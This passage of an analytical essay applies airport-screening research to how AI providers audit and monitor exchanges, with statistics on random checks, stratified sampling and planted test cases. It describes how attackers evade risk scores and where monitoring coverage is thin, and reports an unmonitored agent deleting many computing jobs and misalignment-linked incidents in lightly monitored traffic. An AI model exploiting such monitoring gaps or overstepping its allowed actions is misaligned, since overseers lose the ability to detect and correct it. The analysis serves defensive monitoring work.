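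Brown and colleagues also tested how finely an airport should sort passengers. Sorting by both risk level and flight worked better than sorting by risk level alone, which couldn't give more protection to the flights attackers valued most. The equivalent for AI would be an escalation rate that depends on the subject of the exchange as well as the account. But the researchers assigned each target a random value, so their results are evidence about the method, not about security at any real airport.

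Protecting one target can also move an attack elsewhere. In a game model by Persico and Todd, better targeting reduces crime in the targeted group but not necessarily overall (discussed in Schneier on Security, *An Economic Analysis of Airport Security Screening*, 2006).

### When risk scores help against a strategic attacker

Carnival Booth showed that attackers can use trial runs to make screening by risk score less effective than random selection. Two later models suggest that the outcome depends on how the screener uses the score.

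*An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security* (Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan, 2010) first considers an airport that searches every high-scoring passenger by hand and sends everyone else through a screening device. Using the score this way improves cost, detection, the reliability of alarms and convenience for ordinary passengers only if the score is good enough relative to the device. With a very good device, the score can make all four worse, because a poor score sends passengers to a hand search when the device would have classified them more accurately.

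Results improve if every passenger goes through a device, with one setting for high-scoring passengers and another for the rest. The score then makes alarms more reliable and reduces inconvenience, even when the device is very good.

Cavusoglu, Kwark and colleagues (2013), in *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security*, add attackers who can disguise themselves to get a low score. They find that the better of the two arrangements still does at least as well as screening without a score on total cost, detection and searches of ordinary passengers, though the benefit shrinks as the score becomes easier to fool. Their airport, unlike the one in Carnival Booth, adjusts its whole system to allow for the disguises. If the score became worthless, the airport could give both devices the same setting and lose nothing.

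An AI provider can use an account's risk score to adjust the threshold of a check rather than to decide the outcome directly. If adversaries learn to obtain trusted accounts, the provider can move the thresholds for trusted and untrusted accounts closer together. This works only if the provider notices that trusted accounts have become more dangerous, which is one reason to audit them at random.

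### How much a small random rate deters

If a provider escalates a random 1% of low-scoring exchanges and the second stage catches 90% of the harmful ones, the provider stops 0.9% of the attacks that have already fooled the first stage. By the earlier formula for deterrence, this would discourage only attackers who would lose at least 110 times as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding. It would not deter someone who can resend the query from a new account, because they lose almost nothing by failing.

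The provider can make retries less useful by making the random draw once per account per day, so that resending a query doesn't produce a new draw. But an adversary who discovers that an account has escaped the stricter check can then use that account freely until the next draw.

Random checks are more effective against long projects. If a project needs 100 harmful exchanges and each has an independent 0.9% chance of being caught, the provider has a 60% chance of catching at least one. At a random-check rate of 0.1%, that chance is 9%. Catching one exchange out of 100 does little good by itself, so the provider also has to review the rest of the account's traffic.

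These checks also need capacity. In the earlier queueing example, escalating another 1% of traffic at random would take about 40 servers on top of the existing 230.

### Estimating what the first stage misses

A random audit runs the second stage on a sample of exchanges that the first stage didn't escalate. At 10 million exchanges a day, auditing 0.1% means 10,000 checks. If one unescalated exchange in a million is harmful, the audit finds one about every 100 days.

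On most days, the random checks will therefore find nothing, which is only weak evidence that the first stage is working. If a share *x* of unescalated exchanges is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 10,000 is (1 − *x*)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when *x* is about 3 in 10,000, so a day without finds shows only, with 95% confidence, that the harmful share is below about 3 in 10,000.

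A rate of three in 10,000 would mean about 3,000 harmful exchanges a day. If the first stage correctly escalates 90 harmful exchanges a day, one clean audit is consistent with a miss rate from zero to 97%. After 100 days of audits that found only one harmful exchange, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would still run from about 0.3% to 38%.

Errors by the second stage make the estimate worse. If it wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless exchanges, each day's audit produces 10 false alarms, or about 1,000 for every real find, and people have to sort them out. For a check with miss rate *m* and false positive rate *f*, the standard correction is

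true share = (share marked − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*)

*Catching One in Five* (2026) applies this correction to a language model that checked the conversations of AI agents handling transactions for defects. The model recognised only about a fifth of the types of defect. If such a check marks 10% of cases, the true share with defects is between 29% and 56%, depending on the check's false positive rate. The model marked nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that a result of zero can't put a limit on the true rate unless people independently review the conversations.

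The limit of 3 in 10,000 also holds only if the second stage detects every harmful exchange in the audit. If it detects one in five, the limit rises to 15 in 10,000. If the provider doesn't know the second stage's miss rate, it can't calculate a limit. People therefore need to read some of the exchanges that both checks passed.

A good overall error rate doesn't solve this problem. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) considers medical systems that decide which cases can go without review. If the system's predictions cover the right answer for 90% of all patients, and 22.8% have the condition of interest, the guarantee for patients with the condition is only

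1 − 0.10/0.228 = 56%

Harmful exchanges are far rarer, so for them a 90% guarantee would be worthless, like the accuracy guarantee discussed earlier.

#### Sampling just below the threshold

A provider can learn more from the same number of checks by concentrating them where misses are most likely. Suppose 10 million unescalated exchanges include 10 harmful ones, eight of them among the 500,000 that scored just below the threshold. An exchange in this band is then 76 times as likely to be harmful as one with a lower score.

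To estimate the total number of misses as precisely as possible, the provider should sample each group at a rate proportional to the square root of its risk. This is the same rule as Press's, although the aim is different. Here the provider should sample the upper band about nine times as heavily, which divides the 10,000 checks as follows:

| Scores | Exchanges | Harmful | Checks | Misses that each find represents |
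|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 500,000 | 8 | 3,100 | About 160 |
| Lower | 9,500,000 | 2 | 6,900 | About 1,400 |

The audit now finds a harmful exchange about every 20 days instead of every 100. The last column corrects for the uneven sampling, because a harmful exchange found in the lower group represents many more unchecked exchanges. The variance of the estimate falls by about 60%, the same reduction the provider would get from running two and a half times as many checks at random.

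If every check went to the upper band, the provider would find a harmful exchange about every six days, which would help if it mainly wanted examples for retraining. But it would get no information about attacks that score very low, and a successfully disguised harmful exchange can score that low.

### Planting known test cases

Airports test X-ray screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags. An AI provider can similarly send known attacks through its live system. Because the provider decides how many to send, it doesn't have to wait for real attacks, which are rare. If the first stage misses 100 of 1,000 planted attacks, its miss rate on attacks of that kind is between about 8% and 12%. A random audit that found one missed exchange every 100 days would take 27 years to find 100.

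Planted cases provide an estimate only for attacks that the testers thought of, so they can't replace random audits, which can turn up new kinds of attack. Planted cases also have to arrive through ordinary accounts and resemble ordinary traffic. Otherwise the system, or the people reviewing its flags, may treat them differently.

Planted cases can also reveal that a check isn't running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review on rud.is, says that Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled them also disabled the logs of what they would have flagged. A single planted request from a contractor's account could have exposed the fault on the first day.

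Anthropic instead had to search the stored conversations afterwards. The Next Web reports that Claude Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors' red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That is fairly good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the red-teaming. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have been hired as a red-teamer, a job in which dangerous requests look normal. If one of the 378 transcripts were real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have only an 8% chance of including it. To learn what Sonnet 5 itself missed, staff would also have to read a sample of the transcripts it didn't mark.

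### What providers publish

No AI provider appears to publish the rate at which it audits customer exchanges cleared by its first screening stage. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* mentions regular audits of the company's classifiers but gives no figure.

The closest published rates concern Anthropic's internal traffic, where the company is mainly looking for harmful behaviour by its own models. Rud.is lists these rates from the company's risk report:

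| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Extended reasoning in common agent software | All |
| Other extended reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes false positives and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers. Monitoring rates are broadly higher for riskier traffic, but according to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in traffic monitored at 0.2%. If the system samples each action independently at that rate, it has a 2% chance of sampling at least one action from a ten-action incident and a 63% chance for a 500-action incident. Even then, it may sample only an action that looks harmless by itself.

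Some traffic had no monitoring. In one case, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.
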